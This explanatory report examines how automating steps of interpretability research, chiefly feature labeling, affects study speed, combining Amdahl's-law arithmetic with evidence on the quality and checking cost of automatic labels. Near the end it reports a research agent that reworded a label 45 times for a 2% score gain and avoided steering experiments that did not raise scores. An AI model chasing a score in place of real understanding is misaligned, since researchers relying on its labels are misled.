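# What happens to the pace of interpretability research when AI automates one step of it

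## What are the steps of an interpretability study, and which can AI now do?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Developers write the training procedure for a neural network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a widening gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

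*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists practical uses hoped for from interpretability, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how a model will act in untested situations. It also notes that the research has historically taken a great deal of manual effort, mostly on models smaller than the leading ones. AI systems now do some of that work, which raises the question of how the pace of the research will change.

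### Features, labels and circuits

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network updates. A feature is a direction or unit in this internal activity that responds to a recognizable pattern or concept. For example, a feature for Portuguese is active when the model reads Portuguese text, but not when it reads an English sentence about the Portuguese language. Barez and colleagues also require that turning the feature up or down change the model's behavior, so strengthening the Portuguese feature should push replies toward Portuguese.

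Single neurons often make poor features, because many of them respond to several things that look unrelated. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, work with one that offers 131,072 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B model. The autoencoder rebuilds the model's list of numbers, h, as a sum:

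h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature on the given text. The standard training objective penalizes both the error in the rebuilt list and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty drives most of the z values to zero, so only a few are nonzero on a Portuguese sentence. Ideally, one of those belongs to the Portuguese feature.

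*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can study most neurons directly, without autoencoders, and have misread the neurons that seem confusing. The best-known example, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it responds to a V shape that both share. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to an October 2026 newsroomamerica.com report on the debate it set off. If Cammarata is right, researchers will label neurons instead of autoencoder features, but a person or an AI will still have to write and check the labels.

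A feature label is a short description of what a feature responds to or does. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on Python code for reading and writing files. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a drink.

### One study in five steps

That last example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They examined the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The study predates the wide use of sparse autoencoders on language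 models, but naming what a head does is the same kind of work as labeling a feature.

The first step is choosing a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, based on the behavior to be explained and the findings of earlier work. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The hypothesis is that the model's components carry out something like this rule. If the hypothesis is poorly chosen, the later steps may answer the wrong question, even if they are done carefully. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people define the tasks, and that a circuit found for such a task can describe the model's behavior well on average but badly on any one sentence.

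AI can now produce many testable hypotheses. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that draws its hypotheses from a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies. People set the scientific goal and the criteria for success.

Writing and running experiment code comes second. This step takes in the hypothesis, the model and a set of example sentences, and produces measurements. The main experiment in the 2022 study works as follows:

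1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how far the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John".
2. Run it on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and save what each head produces.
3. Run the original again, but swap in one head's saved output along the direct route to the model's answer.
4. See how much the gap between the two names changes, and repeat for every head.

Three heads in the late layers stood out because the gap fell sharply when the researchers disrupted them. Two others had the opposite effect.

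A mistake in the code or the design tends to produce clean results that measure the wrong thing. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues switched heads off, first by setting a head's output to zero, which gave noisy results. They then replaced the output with its average over sentences with three different names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, so the heads that carry this information could have seemed to have no effect. AI agents now write and run standard experiments like this with little help. Human experts who graded Mechanist's attempts to reproduce published findings gave it higher marks for running experiments than for designing them.

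The third step is labeling, which means putting the measurements into words. With a sparse autoencoder, the labeler reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Wang and colleagues saw that their three heads drew information mostly from the position of "Mary", guessed that the heads copy whatever name they draw on, and called them Name Mover Heads. A follow-up test supported the label. When the researchers simulated a head drawing on a given name, that name was among the five top-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

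Errors in a label carry into later steps, because the account of the whole circuit consists largely of labels joined together. Even a correct label can mislead if it was taken from earlier research on a different task. For example, researchers already knew "induction heads" as heads that continue a repeated sequence, but in this circuit their output points to where the repeated name first appeared. AI has taken over labeling more completely than any other step. AI tools can now describe millions of features, though the quality of the descriptions varies.

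The fourth step is verifying, which means checking whether a label, result or conclusion is right. It starts from the labeled parts and the proposed explanation, and ends in a judgment about how much to trust them. Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit.

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the whole model. With every other head replaced by its average, the circuit kept 87% of the gap between the two names.
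- Minimality: every part should matter. Each one did, though some accounted for only about 1% of the original gap.
- Completeness: if researchers remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, both should get worse to the same degree.

The third test is by far the hardest because there are too many possible sets of parts to try them all. Random sets revealed no problem, but when the researchers searched deliberately, they found some where the circuit and the model differed by almost as much as the model's entire original gap. The explanation was therefore good but incomplete, as the paper openly reports. The paper also reports that the team left out further checks on two kinds of head because of time constraints. This is only one study, so it proves little about whether researchers in the field generally cut checks when time runs short.

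An error in this step leads the researcher either to accept a false explanation or to try to repair a sound one. Software can easily run numerical tests like these, and Mechanist has a separate agent that traces reported results back to completed experiments and repeats them with other data, methods or models. Agents are less reliable at judging what a measurement means. Tan and colleagues found that they often misread their own measurements.

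The last step is writing up, which turns checked results into a document that other people can test and build on. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who has supervised more than 20 papers, argues in *How I Think About My Research Process* that researchers undervalue this step, which exposes holes in the argument and missing experiments. Errors that get published can carry over into later work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used published explanations as an answer key for an automated system and found that some of them were doubtful. One attention head had been labelled a "previous-token head" in published work, but the previous word or word piece was its main source of information in only 42% of the cases examined.

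Language models draft this kind of text easily, and Nanda credits one as co-author of his post. Barez and colleagues propose that AI compile the findings and the report, and that people interpret what the findings imply.

### Failed checks send the researcher back

In practice, these steps form a loop. After finding the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues switched them all off at once to check for copies they had missed. They expected the circuit to fail, but the gap between the two names shrank by only 5%. So they returned to the second step, ran the same search on the damaged model, and found further heads that take over the copying when the usual ones are missing. They selected eight of these, which they also had to describe, and found that the eight did not all behave alike. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

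According to Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher whose hypothesis fails a check must either find a better way to divide the network into parts or form a better hypothesis about what the parts do. They add that papers rarely show this cycle of revision because they present only the final description. Automated systems now follow the same cycle. When a check fails, for example, Mechanist sends the problem back to its hypothesis agent or its experiment agent, and repeats this until the result holds or it reaches its limit on revisions.

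Any estimate of a study's speed has to account for repeated passes through the loop. A faster labeling tool saves time on every pass, but each pass also produces new labels to check. If poor labels cause more checks to fail, extra passes take up some of the time saved.

### One-pass tools and research agents

In a one-pass labeling tool, people decide in advance which experiments to run, and a language model reads the results once and writes a label describing the feature. The model cannot take further measurements if the evidence is ambiguous. The tool may also score the label automatically, by having a second model use it to predict where the feature will be active, but the procedure stays fixed.

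A research agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments with tools over many turns. Haklay and colleagues built one that starts each turn by analyzing the latest results, then writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them and specifies the next experiments. To test whether a head's role in the circuit for Mary and John depended on people and gifts, the agent wrote a new sentence about a company that sends a proposal to a client. It needed an average of 4.5 turns per component.

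A one-pass tool therefore speeds up labeling and, at most, a little of the checking. A research agent also does part of the work of choosing the hypothesis and running the experiments, so its effect on the length of a study is harder to estimate, and there is more to check in its conclusions.

### Working hours, elapsed time and the bottleneck

A tool can make a study faster by reducing its working hours, which are the hours people put into it, or its elapsed time, which is the calendar time from start to finish. It can reduce one and hardly change the other. Suppose a researcher spends two hours preparing a computation that then runs for three days. The computation adds three days of elapsed time but only two working hours. If four people share 40 hours of labeling, they can finish in little more than a day, but the labeling still takes 40 working hours.

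Good records of how researchers divide their time are scarce. Haklay and colleagues say that circuit studies have typically taken substantial time and several researchers. In *how to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) tells newcomers that they will often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is. This is a mentor's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that much of the effort goes into thinking about the experiments, which a labeling tool does not replace.

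The bottleneck is the step that, if sped up further, would most increase the number of trustworthy studies finished. It isn't necessarily the step that takes the most hours. If labels are already produced faster than anyone can check them, doubling their number adds to the backlog without increasing the number of finished studies.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that work on automated interpretability is based on the assumption that manual analysis is the bottleneck. They also warn that human oversight can become the bottleneck once machines do the analysis, so the bottleneck can change over time. If labeling comes to take almost no time, the question is what limits the research next, and how much faster a whole study can get before it reaches that limit.

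## How much faster does a study become when one step is automated?

If a tool labels features 100 times faster, the whole study speeds up by less than that, because forming the hypothesis, writing the code, running the checks and writing up the results still take as long as before. The gain depends on how much of the study's time went into labeling, and it can be calculated with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design.

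### Amdahl's law

The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued that linking many processors together would disappoint engineers who saw it as the only way to make further large gains in computing. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping", or data management. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of a sequential machine.

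His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that a study takes T working hours. One step accounts for a fraction f of them (its step share), so it takes fT hours and everything else takes (1 − f)T. A tool then makes that step s times faster (the step speedup). The step now takes fT/s hours, and everything else still takes (1 − f)T. The overall speedup is the old total divided by the new one, and T cancels out:

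overall speedup = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

f/s stays above zero however large s becomes, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Amdahl's figures fit this limit. If housekeeping falls to 20% of the work and everything else takes no time, the maximum speedup is 1/0.2, or 5, the lower end of his range.

When several steps become faster, each one contributes its own share divided by its own speedup:

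overall speedup = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)

A step that stays the same has a speedup of 1.

The same arithmetic applies in hardware design, where AI can now write the code that describes a circuit. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) supposes that writing this code takes 20% of the time needed to make a design change and get it accepted. If AI writes the code 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the job would be only 1.25 times faster. Wang chose the 20% share and the 20-fold speedup as illustrations.

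The formula also assumes a fixed division of the work, as Lu (2026) points out in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*. It applies to a team that does the same study as before, but not to one that uses a faster tool to take on a larger study.

### A 100-hour study

The following example is illustrative. The hours are invented, and one person does the steps one after another.

| Step | Hours before | Labeling 100 times faster | Code also 10 times faster |
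|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a hypothesis | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Writing and running code | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Labeling features | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Verifying | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing up | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75.25** | **48.25** |
| **Overall speedup** | **1** | **1.33** | **2.07** |

Labeling drops from 25 hours to 15 minutes, and the whole study becomes 1.33 times faster. This is already very close to the limit, since the other steps would still take 75 hours even if labeling took no time. Labeling 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than 14 more minutes.

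Speeding up the code by a factor of 10 saves 27 hours, slightly more than speeding up labeling by a factor of 100, because the code took longer to begin with. With both changes, the study takes 48.25 hours and is 2.07 times faster. Verification still takes 20 hours, but its share of the total has risen from 20% to 41%. If the team could verify twice as fast, it would save another 10 hours and bring the overall speedup to 2.61.

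To become ten times faster, the 100-hour study would have to take 10 hours, which is how long writing up alone takes. Even if code and labels took no time, choosing hypotheses, verifying and writing up would still take 45 hours, so the study could be at most 2.22 times faster. With code and labels still taking 3.25 hours, the team would have to finish the other three steps in 6.75 hours, almost seven times faster than before. Expecting whole studies to become ten times faster therefore means expecting large gains in those three steps too.

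These results depend heavily on the invented time shares, so an estimate for a real study would need that study's actual shares. If labeling took 10% of the original time, making it a hundred times faster would make the whole study 1.11 times faster. The study would be 1.98 times faster if labeling took 50% of the time, and 9.17 times faster if it took 90%.

### Real step shares

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of working hours by step for an interpretability study, but researchers do say which parts are laborious. Circuit tracing, for example, produces a graph of the features behind a model's answer and how much each influences the others. A person then has to sort related features into groups before the graph makes sense. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, call this a time-intensive manual step. They automated it by giving a language model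 the feature descriptions and asking it to form the groups. *ADAG* (2026), which presents another system for automating work on these graphs, describes circuit interpretation as an ad hoc process that needs extensive analysis by researchers.

Remarks like these show that the work is slow, but applying Amdahl's law requires knowing what share of the study's total time it takes. The closest thing to a figure is Nanda's "more than half" for thinking and planning. If that held for a given study, and AI did not speed up the thinking and planning, no combination of other tools could make the study twice as fast.

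Some figures exist for other fields. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 31 PhD students at a US university who research computer systems, such as networks and databases. The students reported spending an average of 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. The paper, which is about AI tools that automate these two stages, describes their combined share as a significant opportunity. By Amdahl's law, however, a project would become only about 1.7 times faster even if both stages took no time.

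The survey was small, and the students estimated their own time. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, calls it a pilot. The shares of time may also differ a good deal in interpretability. A systems researcher can usually test an algorithm by running it in a simulator and measuring its speed or cost. An interpretability researcher has no single measurement that shows whether a feature label is right, so verification could well take a larger share.

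A second set of estimates comes from data science. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports 34 answers from reviewers who were asked how long a study like the ones its AI system produces would take by hand. The answers averaged 37 person-days and ranged from 5 to 90. The longest phases were writing the paper (7.8 days), building the models (7.6) and preparing the data (7.1). Since no phase takes much more than a fifth of the total, fully automating any one of them would make the study at most 1.27 times faster. Checking is not listed as a separate phase, so the reviewers must have counted that time elsewhere or left it out.

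Other studies of AI-assisted research record time in ways that do not show what share of the total each step takes. *Dr. Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how long seven AI researchers spent on ideas, experiments and publication, with and without AI tools. It recorded times in broad bands, such as "under an hour" or "an hour to a day", and left out the time models spent running.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports actual hours, but for a project that already used AI. Over ten days, AI agents wrote multiple-choice questions, and the human work took about 80 hours. Building and operating the agent pipeline took 52.5% of that time, and defining the problem took 10%. These percentages shouldn't be used as f in Amdahl's law, because f is a step's share of the time before automation. In the illustrative study, labeling takes 25% of the time before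 automation and 0.3% afterwards. Using 0.3% as f would make automating labeling look hardly worthwhile.

### Why the longest step may not be the bottleneck

Knowing accurately what share of a study's time each step takes would not be enough to identify which step holds research back. When one person does the steps one after another, an hour saved on any step shortens the study by an hour. In a team, people work at the same time, so some of the hours saved don't make the study finish sooner.

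Programmers have the same problem when they look for the slow part of a program. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) describes a program with two functions that run at the same time, one for about 6.7 seconds and the other for about 6.4. A standard tool for measuring performance assigns 55% of the running time to the first and 45% to the second. Removing the first function entirely would cut the running time by only 4.5%, because the program would still have to wait for the second. Removing the second would save no time. The paper also gives the example of an animation that plays during a download. The animation runs for as long as the download does, but faster animation code would not make the file arrive sooner.

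Research steps can overlap in the same way. Suppose two people share the 100-hour study. They choose the hypothesis and do the first 10 hours of coding. Then one labels features for 25 hours while the other spends the remaining 20 coding hours on experiments to test the labels. Verification and writing follow. The study still takes 100 working hours, but it finishes after 80 hours of office time. If labeling becomes 100 times faster, the working hours fall to 75.25, but the elapsed time falls only to 75 because the second person still needs 20 hours for the code. The speedup is 1.33 in working hours and 1.07 in elapsed time.

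Wang notes that a team can also finish sooner by overlapping generation and verification, even if the total work stays the same.

A step can limit how many studies a group finishes even if another step takes more hours. Suppose one expert verifies all of a group's results and has 10 hours a week to do it. Each study needs 20 hours of verification, so the group can finish at most one study every two weeks. Labeling takes 25 hours per study, but three assistants share it and easily keep up. Automating the labeling would free the assistants for other work, but the group wouldn't finish any more studies.

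A stage of research can take most of the time without being what limits the quality of the result. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which covers AI research in general, reports how long AI agents spent on each stage of a project. Experiments took 67–83% of the running time, but when the researchers repeated the projects with one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, on much more powerful processors, the average score of its work fell slightly. They concluded that computing power was not the main constraint. The scores measure quality, so they don't show how much time faster machines could save.

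The most direct way to find a bottleneck is to change the speed of one step and measure how the output changes. Curtsinger and Berger's software does this for programs. It can't speed up a line of code directly, so it briefly pauses everything else whenever that line runs, which has the same relative effect. A research group could do something similar by assigning extra people to one step for a few months and counting how many studies the group finishes.

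Their experiments also found lines of code that would slow the program down if they ran faster, because they would interfere with other work. Faster labeling could likewise slow a study if it gave the people who verify results more to check.

### When automation creates checking

Amdahl's law assumes that the other steps stay as they were. A person who labels a feature by hand has read the evidence for it and has already done some of the checking along the way. When a model writes the label, someone may have to go back to the evidence to see whether the label fits. If this adds c hours of checking beyond what the study needed before, the formula becomes:

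overall speedup = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s + c)

In the illustrative study, faster labels and code cut the total to 48.25 hours. Another 15 hours of checking raises it to 63.25 hours and reduces the overall speedup from 2.07 to 1.58. Verification then takes 35 hours, or 55% of the total.

The 15 hours are invented, like the other figures, but there is good reason to expect some extra checking. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, finds that AI can often produce plausible results faster than it can show that they are correct. Song and colleagues cite studies in which reading, confirming and revising an assistant's output interrupted programmers' work and reduced their confidence. Neither source is about interpretability or gives a value for c.

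How much extra checking would cancel the benefit completely? Automated labeling breaks even when the added hours equal the hours saved:

c = fT(1 − 1/s) = 25 × (1 − 1/100) = 24.75 hours

Beyond that point, the study takes longer than it did with manual labeling. A faster tool raises the limit only slightly, and the limit cannot exceed the 25 hours that labeling originally took.

The break-even point counts all hours equally, but some are often more valuable than others. If assistants used to write the labels and only an expert can check them, 20 hours of extra checking would make the expert much busier, even though total hours would fall slightly. If the expert's time is already the bottleneck, the group would finish fewer studies.

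A team could skip the extra checks and keep the speedup of 2.07, but the comparison would be unfair because the faster study would be less trustworthy. Wang makes the same point about hardware and proposes measuring the time until a change has passed every required check, instead of the time until the code is ready.

If bad labels force the team to repeat all the coding, labeling and verification, repeating them takes another 23.25 hours even with the faster tools. The study then takes 71.5 hours and the speedup drops to 1.40, not counting any extra checking.

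Saving time on checking helps a great deal for the same reason. In a fuller version of Wang's illustration, verification takes 70 of 100 units of time and writing the code takes 20. Writing the code 20 times faster reduces the total to 81 units. If good records also let the engineers reuse three quarters of their earlier checks, and keeping those records takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5, a speedup of 3.08. An interpretability team that revises one label might likewise repeat only the checks that depend on it, if it knows which ones do.

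If the 25 hours of feature labeling covered 500 features at three minutes each, automating it saves time only if the extra checking takes less than about three minutes per label. If the team uses the tool to label 5,000 features instead, the 24.75 hours saved allow about 18 seconds of checking per label. That may be enough to glance at a label and a few example texts, but it is hardly enough to test whether the label is right. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how many labels a researcher can safely accept without a closer look.

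## How good are automatic feature labels, and how much checking do they leave?

An automatic label costs a fraction of a cent, and most labels describe roughly the right kind of text. But when people check labels closely, they find that about a third or more are misleading, and the scores that labeling tools assign do not reliably show which ones.

### How a tool writes and scores a label

A widely used procedure is the one that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues set out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and released as a free software library called Delphi. It has four steps:

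1. Run the model on a large body of text (10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and record where each feature is active.
2. For one feature, pick 40 short excerpts in which it is active. Mark the tokens that activate it and note how strongly they do so.
3. Give the excerpts to a language model and ask it for a label that fits them all.
4. Give the label to a scoring model, along with new excerpts, and see how well it can predict where the feature is active.

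The fourth step usually takes two forms. In detection, the scoring model identifies which whole excerpts activate the feature. If the label is about the "tight end" position in American football, the model should pick an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about a defensive end. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scoring model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. It should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about".

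A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. Delphi's label for one feature, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% on fuzzing and 43% on detection. The scoring model could match a marked "is" to the label, but so many sentences contain such a verb that it could not predict which ones would activate the feature.

Guessing gives a score of about 50%. In one set of tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, while labels assigned to features at random scored 51% on both. Embedding scoring, which takes less compute, converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measures whether the label is closer to the active excerpts than to the inactive ones.

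### From neurons to millions of features

The approach goes back to an OpenAI paper by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked it to explain the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token in other texts, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

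OpenAI generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations and found high error rates even among those with the most confident scores.

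Predicting a value for every token is also expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paulo and colleagues later estimated that writing the labels alone would cost $200 per million features.

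The same paper estimates that scoring the labels of 100,000 features by detection and fuzzing, with 100 excerpts per test, costs about $1,260, roughly 60 times the cost of writing the labels. That is still only about a cent per label, so money is not a serious obstacle to machine scoring. The main question is whether the scores can replace a person's judgment.

### What the scores miss

Some evidence supports the scores. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted excerpts that activated the features. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The scores are also repeatable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran an automatic labeling test five times on one autoencoder, and the scores averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004.

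Repeating a test does not show that it measures the right thing, though. Chanin checked several other measures against artificial data whose true features were known, but could not check label scores this way because they need real text.

Labels can be too broad and still lose few points, which is a known weakness of the test. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but randomly chosen inactive excerpts rarely contain "stop", so the test seldom exposes the error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter design. Two language models write labels and test each other's, and some of the inactive excerpts activate a similar feature.

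Labels can also be too narrow, especially if the labeling model is given only the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), 85% of the activations predicted from the labels were real, but only 64% of the real activations were predicted. The paper attributes the misses to labels based on top examples.

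Even a high score can overstate how well a label works on ordinary text, because half the excerpts in a typical test activate the feature, while most features are active in less than 0.1% of ordinary text. Suppose that, using a label, the scoring model recognizes 85% of the excerpts that activate the feature and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. The label scores 90% on a balanced test. But in 10,000 ordinary excerpts, 10 of which activate the feature, the model would pick out eight or nine of those 10 and about 500 that don't activate it.

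A label can also be right about every text that activates a feature and still give the wrong idea of what the feature does. For example, a feature labeled "harmful requests" might respond to only some harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, but the label scores didn't show which ones.

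### Fifty labels checked by hand

The most detailed check of Delphi's labels comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who took part in the autumn 2025 round of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). They examined the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activity, including weak activity, and fit in one or two short sentences. It also had to withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

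By these criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

- Seven did not match the range of texts that activate the feature, for example because they were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
- Two were factually wrong. One described "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One spent 89 words listing days and times when 14 words were enough.

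Parkhamchuk and Payne then built a research agent to avoid these failures. It could look at weaker activations, write sentences to test its hypotheses, and turn a feature up to see how the model's output changed. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Running it on all 16,384 features in this autoencoder would cost about $6,400 to $27,900, compared with about $3 for simple labels at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated.

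In runs on features that Delphi had got wrong, the agent sometimes did better. Delphi had linked one feature to the word "on", for example, and the agent correctly linked it to nouns about television. On the standard scores, however, it showed no advantage. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi, the agent and human interpretability researchers on 27 features:

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
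|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Research agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Delphi and the agent each had the best average on 13 features, and the human experts on only one.

### Why the careful labels scored badly

The human experts wrote their labels to meet the five criteria, so the labels included exceptions, weak activations and effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne think these qualifications confused the scoring model. One expert wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Any text containing "so far" fits both labels, so the scoring model probably applied the fuller one badly.

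A label that correctly describes a feature's effect on the output may still score poorly on detection, which tests how well the label predicts which texts activate the feature. An expert's label said that one feature anticipates that the next token will relate to applications, and it scored 55%. Delphi's label for the same feature described the input instead and scored 85.5%.

The embedding scores support this reading, since the human labels lost less than two points there. But some human labels may simply have been worse, and the people who judged them better had set the criteria themselves. Paulo and colleagues found that human and automatic labels scored similarly. However, EleutherAI had already warned that people do not always aim for high scores when they write labels, and the SPAR experts were deliberately aiming for something else.

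Giving the agent access to the scores made matters worse. In one run it tested four theories about a feature over five rounds, then reworded the feature's label 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further. It rarely used the tool for changing the model's output, because the results did not improve its scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. A research team that selects labels by score may therefore get higher scores without learning more about the features.

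*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports better results for agents. Its agent revises a label up to four times, and a revised version ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But the ranking used the same measures that guided the revisions, and it compared up to four revised labels with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance, so the win rates alone are weak evidence of improvement.

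### Would a stronger labeling model help?

The SPAR results cover one layer of one small model, and 27 features are too few to show whether the agent or Delphi performs better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, wrote and scored all the automatic labels. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes and score careful labels more accurately.

Some evidence suggests that label quality depends on which model writes the labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for features in Gemma-2-9B by having a language model write texts to match each label and counting how many activated the feature. With the default labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, which GPT-4o mini wrote, 21% to 28% of the texts activated the feature, depending on the layer. With labels from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39% to 49% did. A model trained in the study to write labels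 reached 46% to 55%, though its training rewarded success on much the same test.

Even with the best labels, therefore, about half of the generated texts did not activate the feature. Some of these failures may be due to the features themselves, because Tian and colleagues showed that a feature may not activate on texts that closely resemble the ones that do activate it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, also found that many of the problems lie in the features. They used 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9B, each labeled by three language models. Three experts reviewed the labels and each assigned between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand. Software extended their judgments to the rest. By this method, only 45% to 51% of the features had labels that explained them well. Most of the others were active on texts with no pattern that the experts could see. A better labeling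 model can do little with such features except report that it found no pattern.

The percentages are rough because the software extended the experts' judgments poorly. Kim and colleagues compared both the original and the extended judgments with a reference set of 233 features that one researcher had judged more slowly with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the extended ones scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained many difficult cases, so the software may do better on ordinary features.

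### How much checking is left

The three SPAR failures of readability are a nuisance, but they don't lead to wrong conclusions. Leaving them out, 16 of the 50 labels, or 32%, could mislead a researcher. If an explanation rests on five such labels and the errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15, or 15%

With ten labels, the chance that all of them are right is about 2%. To have a 90% chance that all five labels are right, each would need to be right about 98% of the time.

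Fifty labels give only an approximate error rate. If they are typical, the true rate for this autoencoder is probably between 21% and 46%, so the chance that all five labels in an explanation are right is between 5% and 31%. This range assumes that errors are independent, but labels in the same explanation may tend to be right or wrong together. The chance would then be higher, up to 68% if all five were always right or wrong together. It may be lower for explanations that involve many features near the model's output, because EleutherAI found that some of these features could be understood only from the words they promote.

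A team can measure its own error rate by checking a random sample. For a margin of five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of labels needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

Here p is the expected error rate. With the full failure rate of 38%, n is about 360, and with 32% it is about 335. For an autoencoder with a million features, n is nearly the same as for one with 16,000.

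Experts in the study by Kim and colleagues took about 45 to 55 seconds per feature to decide whether the labels were adequate, using software designed for the task. The reference set took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. At these rates, checking a sample of 360 features would take about 5 to 12 hours, and checking all 16,384 would take about 200 to 560 hours.

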